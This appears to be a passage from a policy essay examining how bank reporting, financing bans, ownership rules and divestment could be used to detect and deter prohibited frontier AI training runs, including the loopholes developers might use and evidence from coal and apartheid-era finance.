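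Investigators seem to find banks' reports useful. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed more than 5,000 staff at six law-enforcement agencies. At every agency, most respondents said they had used the reports to start or assist new investigations, and 72% of all respondents had used them in existing cases. The tax authority's criminal investigators found a related filing on the main subject in more than 83% of the cases they recommended for prosecution over three years. The 83% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds because banks must also report every cash transaction above $10,000, so a filing may have had little to do with the crime.

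The number of suspicious-activity reports rose from just over 60,000 in 1996 to 3.6 million in 2022. A bank risks a penalty if it misses a crime but rarely suffers for filing an unnecessary report, so it has reason to report too much. Judge and Kashyap caution that the rise may also reflect more fraud and better detection, and that the available data can't separate these causes.

Specific guidance seems to produce better reports. After Russia invaded Ukraine, FinCEN told banks how sanctioned Russians might hide their money. It later examined 7,000 reports and found 454 that described transactions linked to oligarchs, senior officials or sanctioned people. Most of the 454 mentioned FinCEN's guidance. Banks might have reported some of these transactions anyway, but an AI regulator would probably get better reports by giving banks a list of developers and warning signs than by asking them to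 look for dangerous AI in general.

Compliance costs are hard to separate from the rest of a bank's spending. The $274 billion estimate that Egan and Heim cite comes from a survey by LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. The estimate was up from $214 billion in 2020.

### Lawful customers and the 2025 order on fair banking

Banks sometimes protect themselves by avoiding a whole type of customer. The OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks it supervises and reported that between 2020 and 2023 they restricted lawful businesses in nine sectors, including coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Most restrictions were based on concerns about reputation. Digital assets were the main sector in which banks often cited financial crime, so the review provides little evidence of how many customers lose their accounts because of money-laundering rules.

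It also counted extra approvals as restrictions. Adam Levitin, a law professor quoted by Banking Dive, called the report a "nothing burger" because it had found heightened review, not denials of service. The OCC's final report in October 2026 drew on nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents. The OCC still couldn't measure the full extent of the problem, according to National Law Review's *OCC Final Report on Debanking Focuses on Subjective Risk Practices* (2026). The OCC's final report cites no violation of law.

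The final report adds that the restrictions may have fallen hardest on smaller businesses, while exceptions preserved lucrative relationships. The same could easily happen in AI. A bank worried about a vague financing ban might hire experts to check a $5 billion loan to OpenAI but refuse a $2 million loan to a university spin-off, even though OpenAI is far more likely to train a prohibited model.

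President Trump had ordered the review in August 2025 in an executive order, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, that targets banks that refuse or restrict customers because of their political or religious beliefs, or because the bank dislikes their lawful business for political reasons. Under the order, banks are supposed to base these decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It also required federal regulators to remove reputation risk from their guidance and to look for banks that had broken the law.

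The OCC and FDIC turned part of this into a binding rule for themselves, which took effect in June 2026. They can no longer criticize a bank over reputation risk, or encourage it to drop a customer solely because the customer runs a lawful business that regulators dislike and consider a reputation risk. Mondaq's *FDIC And OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use Of Reputation Risk* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't force banks to serve anyone. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to investigate banks, although Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that this could test the limits of its authority.

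Congress could still ban loans for certain AI, because the order protects lawful business and the banned activity would no longer be lawful. But the order does prevent supervisors from quietly discouraging banks from funding frontier developers without a new statute. Under the order, a bank that refused a developer because the loan might be illegal would have a good defense, provided it had reviewed that particular loan. A policy of refusing every AI company would be harder to defend, especially in states with their own fair-access laws, such as Florida.

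### Watching a few large deals

Large AI deals should be much easier to monitor than ordinary payments. Suppose there are 20 frontier developers, each with 18 large suppliers and investors, the number Cape Fear Advisors counted for Anthropic. If reviewing each of the 360 relationships took 200 hours a year, it would take about 45 full-time staff. Reviewing 3.6 million suspicious-activity reports for ten minutes each would take about 375 staff.

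Lawyers negotiate financing deals over weeks or months and leave detailed contracts, whereas money launderers try to leave as little evidence as possible. A regulator could require both sides of each deal to report it, then compare their reports. That would fill the gaps that Cape Fear Advisors found between Anthropic's filings and its partners'.

This advantage depends on a high threshold. A run of 10²⁵ operations might cost $14 million, and relatively few AI companies sign contracts that large. If better training methods forced the government to lower the threshold, a prohibited run might cost only $500,000. Payments of that size are routine, so the regulator would again have to search through many harmless ones.

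Some large deals also involve no payment that a bank could stop. Broadcom, for example, accepts notes as rent, which a monitor that tracked only bank transfers would miss.

### Matching money with chips

A regulator could learn more by comparing financial records with compute records. In the Texas example, the loan file shows that the company bought 7,500 chips. Suppose the data centre reports that 5,500 of them are running existing models for customers, and doesn't account for the other 2,000. At the speed and utilization assumed earlier, those 2,000 chips would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the regulator would have several months to find out where they were. The mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, but it wouldn't prove a crime, because the chips might be spares or the supplier might not have delivered them yet.

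The comparison would help because the two sets of records come from different people. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on AI companies to report on themselves, although those companies may have reasons to hide the results. To conceal the 2,000 chips, a developer would need both false figures from the data centre and a lender or supplier willing to support them. For Google or Meta, which might have no lender, the regulator could instead use the chip maker's invoices and the auditor's records of equipment purchases.

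Monitoring financing would help less with chips that a developer already owns and has declared. If the developer moves 2,000 chips from serving customers to training, the financial records don't change, so the regulator would need measurements of how the chips were running.

Current law would probably hinder the AI regulator from combining FinCEN's reports with cloud companies' records, because the reports are confidential and the companies promise their customers privacy. A statute would have to let the regulator combine them and limit what it could do with them. Judge and Kashyap describe a tension between effective monitoring, civil liberties and access to banking. Trump's order condemns banks for helping the government look for customers with particular political views, which suggests that broad access to payment records would face strong opposition.

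However, the regulator wouldn't need broad access. For each large deal, the lender could report the borrower, the site and the number of chips financed, and the data centre could report how many chips it had and what they were used for. The regulator could then find the missing 2,000 chips without seeing anyone's payment history.

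## Ways around a financing ban, and whether cutting off money works

Even if a regulator could see every large loan, a developer might pay for a prohibited training run with money the ban didn't cover. It could use its own earnings, borrow for another purpose, lease chips from a company that did the borrowing, or raise money abroad. Legislators could close most of these gaps, some more easily than others. Closing them would be worthwhile only if developers behave differently when money is scarce, and most of the evidence on that comes from coal companies and other polluters.

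### Developers that pay from earnings

A financing ban has the least effect on companies that don't need outside money. The table compares the cash that Google's parent, Alphabet, generated from operations in 2026 with its capital spending. The figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

| Period in 2026 | Cash from operations | Capital spending | Difference |
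|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $84.9 billion | $80.6 billion | +$4.3 billion |
| July to September | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Nine months | $127.1 billion | $132.0 billion | −$4.8 billion |

Alphabet more than covered the third-quarter gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares. Meta also spent slightly more than it generated that quarter, $34.9 billion against $32.8 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese review of the big technology companies' results. It also cites the rating agency S&P's forecast that six of the largest spenders, including Alphabet and Meta, will have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027.

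Investors therefore have more influence over these groups than they had a few years ago, but mainly over how fast the groups build data centres. A frontier model costs much less than that construction. Anthropic's whole computing bill for the first half of 2026 was about a tenth of the cash that Alphabet's operations generated in the same six months. If investors cut Alphabet off completely, it could postpone some data centres and still pay for a prohibited training run.

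A rule against a group spending its own earnings on such a run would in effect ban the run, as would the domestic version of the outbound investment rule. Legislators might as well ban the run directly.

### General-purpose loans

A loan for one project can free a developer's own cash for another, just as a loan for a truck factory could free a munitions maker's cash for munitions. If a developer with $1 billion in cash borrows another $1 billion for a data centre and spends the loan as promised, it can use its own cash for a $1 billion prohibited training run. A ban like Switzerland's, which covers general loans only if they are a pretence for funding prohibited work, would not cover this loan.

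A ban on all lending to the developer would prevent this, but would also block the loan for the harmless data centre. A narrower rule would require every large loan agreement to include a promise by the developer that neither it nor any company it controlled would carry out a prohibited run until it had repaid the loan. The promise would apply regardless of which money paid for the run. If the developer broke it, the lender could demand its money back, and would commit an offence only if it learned of the run and kept paying.

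The promise would protect less against a developer with plenty of cash, which could repay the loan and carry on. It would also work less well for bonds than for bank loans. A bank can demand early repayment in a day, but under most American bond contracts, holders of at least 25% of an issue have to act together to demand it, and they may take months to organize.

### Special-purpose companies and the 50% rule

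In October 2025, Meta announced a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to build a data centre in Louisiana for about $27 billion. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta rents the buildings. If a law had forbidden only loans to Meta, lenders could still have financed this venture.

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself isn't on any list. Since 2014 the office has added together the stakes of different sanctioned parties. The table shows how the rule would apply to a company that leases chips if a financing ban used a list of developers.

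| Who owns the leasing company | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One listed developer owns 60% | Yes | It owns more than half |
| Two listed developers own 30% and 20% | Yes | Their stakes add up to 50% |
| A holding company owns 50%, and a listed developer owns half the holding company | Yes | The holding company counts as listed, so its whole stake counts |
| A listed developer owns 49% and a fund owns 51% | No | Running the company doesn't count, only owning it |
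| A listed developer owns 20% and funds own 80%, as in Louisiana | No | The developer's stake is far too small |

The third row shows how strict the rule can be, since the developer's real share of the leasing company is only 25%. The fourth shows how easily a developer could avoid it by selling 1%. British sanctions also cover companies that a sanctioned person controls, and a similar test would cover many such cases. But it might still miss the Louisiana data centre, because a tenant with a minority stake doesn't necessarily control its landlord.

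For AI, a rule about who uses the chips would be better than one about who owns them. A law could treat a loan for a data centre as a loan to the tenant whenever the tenant's rent is expected to repay most of it. Lenders already read the lease, so they would know whose plans to check. They would have to check again if the tenant sublet the building.

### Suppliers who take shares instead of cash

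Chip makers and cloud companies can support a developer without lending it money. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought Anthropic's $26 billion private placement, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so some of that $26 billion will probably return to the companies that paid it.

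Those investors paid cash, and a bank could have stopped the payments. A cloud company could instead provide $1 billion of computing time in return for $1 billion of the developer's shares, and no bank would see a payment. Google made a similar deal when it supplied chips to Character Technologies in return for a convertible note. To cover such deals, a ban would have to define financing as providing anything of value on credit, at a discount or for a stake. New Zealand's law on cluster munitions already covers assets of every kind.

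The ban would be hardest to enforce against discounts, because large customers usually get them. A regulator could compare what the developer pays with what similar customers pay. If others would pay $1 billion for the same chips and the developer pays $700 million, the supplier has contributed $300 million.

Legislators would probably want to exempt ordinary invoices, which customers often have 30 or 60 days to pay, but this would leave a large gap. A developer renting 50,000 chips at $2 an hour each could perform 10²⁶ operations in 58 days, run up a bill of $139 million and finish before the first payment was due. The exemption should not apply to chips rented for a training run above the threshold.

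### Index funds and the 2026 share listings

Anthropic's shares closed below their $83 offer price as late as November 25 but reached $121.04 on December 3, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). That made the company worth $1.58 trillion, slightly less than Meta. On December 21 it will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. New companies used to wait months to join, but now they can do so after 15 trading days.

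More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the Nasdaq-100, and they may have to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026). A saver who owns such a fund will become a part-owner of a frontier developer without choosing to. The purchases would be about 0.75% of the funds' assets, so if Anthropic were the only company a ban covered, the Dutch exception for index funds would let them keep every share.

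Closing this gap would achieve little, because the $6 billion goes to shareholders who sell, not to Anthropic. If the demand raises Anthropic's share price, though, the company can raise more money from each new share it sells. A sensible ban would forbid buying new shares from a prohibited developer but allow trading between investors. Index funds would still help the developer a little, because investors who buy new shares count on being able to sell them later.

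OpenAI expected to list its shares in 2026 but now plans to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has also reduced its current funding round from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and had not completed it by December 1.

The timing of a ban would therefore matter a great deal. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the listing and private placement brought in $107.3 billion. EconoTimes also reports the sale of another 147 million shares, which would add about $12.2 billion at the offer price. The total is about $251 billion before fees and later spending, or 3.6 times what Anthropic has to pay for purchases and leases within 12 months of September. If Congress banned new financing now, Anthropic could continue for quite a while, but OpenAI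 would have to change its plans much sooner.

### State-backed funds and lenders abroad

Investors from the United Arab Emirates and Coatue, an American investment firm, are leading OpenAI's funding round, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). MGX, a fund backed by the Abu Dhabi government, had already invested in OpenAI in 2024. If American investors had to withdraw, OpenAI could offer such funds a larger stake or a lower price. A government may also want access to models and data centres at home, so it might invest on terms that a pension fund would refuse.

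Fining another country's sovereign wealth fund would be legally and diplomatically awkward. Forbidding American developers to accept the fund's money for a prohibited training run is easier. A developer might set up a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi to receive the money and train the model there, but the subsidiary would still need American chips, and the US government could refuse an export licence.

A rule for the recipient would also cover money that has passed through several countries. Suppose a bank in Tokyo lends SoftBank $5 billion and SoftBank uses it to buy new OpenAI shares. An American ban on financiers might not bind the bank or SoftBank, but OpenAI would break the recipient rule by taking the money for a prohibited run. The rule wouldn't help if the developer were also abroad, as with a Chinese company borrowing from a Chinese bank.

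In that case the United States could threaten the bank. A presidential order of December 2023 allowed the Treasury to cut foreign banks off from American accounts if they handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry, and many banks in China and Turkey then became reluctant to process Russian payments. The threat is powerful against most large international banks because they need dollars, but it works poorly against a small bank that does all its business at home. Using it often would also encourage other governments to find alternatives to the dollar. An agreement among the main financial centres would be better, if they could reach one.

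Not every government would want to join. Norway's oil fund has long excluded companies for ethical reasons, but in November 2025 the country's parliament suspended new exclusions during a review of the rules. The government had worried that the fund might have to sell its shares in some of the world's largest technology companies. Countries less interested in ethical investment than Norway will probably be harder to persuade.

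### Why selling shares has little effect

A pension fund that sells Alphabet shares to another investor can affect Alphabet only by lowering its share price, which means the company has to offer new investors a higher expected return. This required return is the company's cost of capital, and when it rises, fewer projects are worthwhile.

Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, calculated how large this effect is likely to be. It depends on the share of all investment wealth that belongs to people who refuse to hold the targeted companies (*s*), the targeted companies' share of the market (*d*), and the correlation between their returns and those of other companies (*ρ*). In a simplified version, with two equally volatile groups of shares, the increase in the cost of capital is:

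*P* × *d* × *s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *P* is roughly the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe bonds. The last term is usually small. If the targeted shares rise and fall with the rest of the market, other investors can buy them in place of similar shares without much more risk, so they need only a small discount.

Suppose *P* is 6%, the targeted technology groups make up 20% of the market, and the correlation is 0.9. If investors with 10% of all wealth refuse to hold the groups' shares, the cost of capital rises by about 0.025 percentage points. If investors with half of all wealth refuse, it rises by 0.23 points. On the $12.4 billion of shares that Alphabet sold in the third quarter, 0.23 points is about $28 million a year, which wouldn't affect a company that spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings that quarter.

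Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that investors who refuse to hold a company's shares would have to own more than 80% of all investment wealth to raise its cost of capital by more than one percentage point. They also found that joining or leaving an American index of socially responsible companies had little effect on a company's cost of capital. Their result depends on other investors being free to buy the shares, as they are when a few funds divest voluntarily. A legal ban might remove most of those buyers. By the same calculation, a ban covering investors with 95% of all investment wealth would raise the cost of capital by more than four percentage points.

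### When banks stop lending

Banks seem to have more effect when they refuse to lend. Green and Vallee, in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, studied banks that had promised to reduce or end lending to the coal industry. Compared with coal companies whose usual banks had adopted weak policies or none, those whose banks had adopted strong ones borrowed less afterwards, became smaller, and were more likely to close coal-fired power plants. These companies evidently couldn't replace all the lost loans.

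The comparison is useful because banks adopted these policies for the whole industry, and mostly not because of trouble at one borrower. But the companies that borrowed from banks with strong policies might have done worse anyway, for example because they operated in countries with stricter climate laws. Competition from cheap gas and renewable power was also making coal plants less profitable, which may have made companies more willing to close them. Many investors, by contrast, still expect frontier AI to be very profitable.

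South Africa under apartheid allows a rough comparison between selling shares and withdrawing credit. *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) found that campaigns to sell shares in companies doing business there had little visible effect on those companies' value. In the summer of 1985, the American bank Chase Manhattan stopped renewing short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other foreign banks followed. By September the government had frozen repayments on about $14 billion of foreign debt. This shows how powerful withdrawing credit can be, but not that the banks acted on principle, since Chase was worried about losing its money during the unrest. Apartheid itself lasted until the early 1990s.

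A bank that refuses a loan withholds money the borrower would have received. A new lender has to spend time learning about the borrower and may suspect that the old one left for a good reason. Loans, unlike shares, also have to be repaid, so a borrower that still needs the money must persuade lenders again every few years. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy second-hand shares on an exchange. Buying new shares from a private developer is more like lending, because the developer receives the money and only a limited number of investors can supply it.

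### How a shortage of money can make a company worse

Making financing scarce may also increase the harm it is meant to reduce. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, compared the 20% of large companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue to the 20% with the lowest. By that measure, the average company in the first group emitted about 260 times as much. When financing became more expensive for these heavy polluters, their emissions per dollar of revenue rose, and when it became cheaper, those emissions fell. The cleaner companies barely changed either way.

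Hartzmark and Shue argue that a polluter in financial trouble needs cash quickly, so it keeps its old equipment running and puts off cleaner equipment that would take years to pay for itself. However, their main measure is emissions relative to revenue, which can rise even as a struggling company's total emissions fall, if its revenue falls faster.

An AI developer might similarly respond by cutting its spending on safety. Suppose it has a $10 billion budget, with $2 billion for serving customers, $7 billion for a new training run and $1 billion for testing the result. If a ban with many gaps reduces the budget to $9 billion, the managers can keep the run and drop the tests. If a tighter ban reduces it to $5 billion, they can't afford the run at all. A small shortage could therefore be worse than none, while a large one would prevent the dangerous project.

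But a polluter's dirty factory already exists and is cheap to keep running, whereas a more capable AI model must first be trained, which is expensive. A developer that runs out of money can still sell its existing models. If the main danger comes from new, more powerful models, a shortage of money would reduce it more directly than it reduces pollution. Hartzmark and Shue's warning applies much more strongly if the danger comes from releasing today's models with poor safeguards.

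### Which developers would feel it

Among frontier developers, the coal evidence seems most relevant to OpenAI. It had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter and struggles to get cheap loans because it has no official credit rating, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which draws on Financial Times reports. The $15 billion it had raised by mid-November would cover roughly three months of losses at that rate, so a few large investors could make a real difference by refusing to fund it.

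In October, some investors reduced the amounts they had planned to commit to OpenAI. OpenAI responded by asking for less money at a lower valuation and by approaching family offices and wealthy individuals, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*. So far, OpenAI seems to have changed how it raises money more than how it spends it. It forecasts that its revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027. If that is right, it could become less dependent on its investors, and their influence could decline within a year or two.

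Google is at the other extreme. Alphabet could pay for frontier training without borrowing, so Green and Vallee's result has limited relevance, while Berk and van Binsbergen's applies to anyone who sells Alphabet shares. Microsoft is even less exposed. It generated $18.6 billion more than it spent in the third quarter, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. It also spent less than planned on data centres, but this was because outside suppliers delivered late, so it isn't evidence that worried investors had made the company more cautious.

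Anthropic used to resemble OpenAI in this respect, but since its listing it has been closer to Google. It had an operating loss of only $567 million in the third quarter, on revenue of almost $17 billion, according to The Tech Portal. A ban would eventually affect it, because its commitments of $895 billion are far larger than its cash. Smaller companies trying to catch up would be affected immediately. A ban could therefore protect the companies that are already ahead, even if they are the ones most likely to train a dangerous model.

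Compute providers that borrow heavily may respond to financial pressure sooner than developers. CNA reports that Oracle, which builds data centres for OpenAI, has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030, and expects its capital spending to peak this fiscal year and next. Investors were becoming nervous about the industry's debts when Oracle made the promise, which may be why it did so, though it may also have finished planning the sites it wanted. If lenders can slow Oracle, they can indirectly slow a developer that rents from it.

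### Should investors avoid only developers that are short of money?

These differences support an argument by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He advised people worried about AI not to invest in any company that might be short of funds, because their money would help the company move faster. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which had so much cash that a small investor's choice would hardly affect them.

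The principle still seems right, but the list of companies needs regular updating. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations generated in the 12 months to September 2026, according to 王, so it no longer has unlimited cash, although it can still borrow easily. Anthropic would probably have been on the list of companies to avoid in 2023, but an investor who buys its shares on Nasdaq today gives it almost nothing. For an investor who wants to do the least harm, whether the money goes to the developer matters more than which developer it is.

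Some charities might even have a reason to buy the shares. Roth Tran argues in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that an organization opposed to a company can gain by owning more of it, because the investment pays best when the company does the most harm and the organization needs the most money. An AI safety charity that held Alphabet shares would have more to spend if AI advanced quickly. The strategy fails if AI advances so quickly that money can no longer help.

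Supporters of exclusion reply that it works mainly through stigma rather than financial pressure. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded Assets and the Fossil Fuel Divestment Campaign*, reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and South Africa. They expected selling shares to have little direct effect, but thought stigma could do far more damage by putting off customers, employees and politicians. Restrictive laws followed in almost every case they reviewed. The campaigns may not have caused those laws, because public anger about apartheid or smoking could have produced both.

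AI finance shows little sign of such stigma yet. The investors in the Financial Times' account of OpenAI's delayed listing complained about the company's valuation and the reliability of its figures, although the headline of Estrada (2026), *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, connects the delay with safety concerns. Anthropic completed the largest share sale on record two months after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, so the danger evidently didn't deter buyers.

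Exclusion could also increase the legal risk for investors who stay. If a large pension fund publishes a detailed explanation of why it won't finance a developer, for example because the developer released a model that had failed its own safety tests, the developer's lenders can't easily claim that nobody warned them. That might help a victim who sues for negligence, or a regulator enforcing a rule about what a diligent investor should have known, though it would help much less under the stricter test for aiding and abetting. A fund that wants this effect should publish specific evidence about a particular project, because a general statement that frontier AI is dangerous would give other investors nothing to check.
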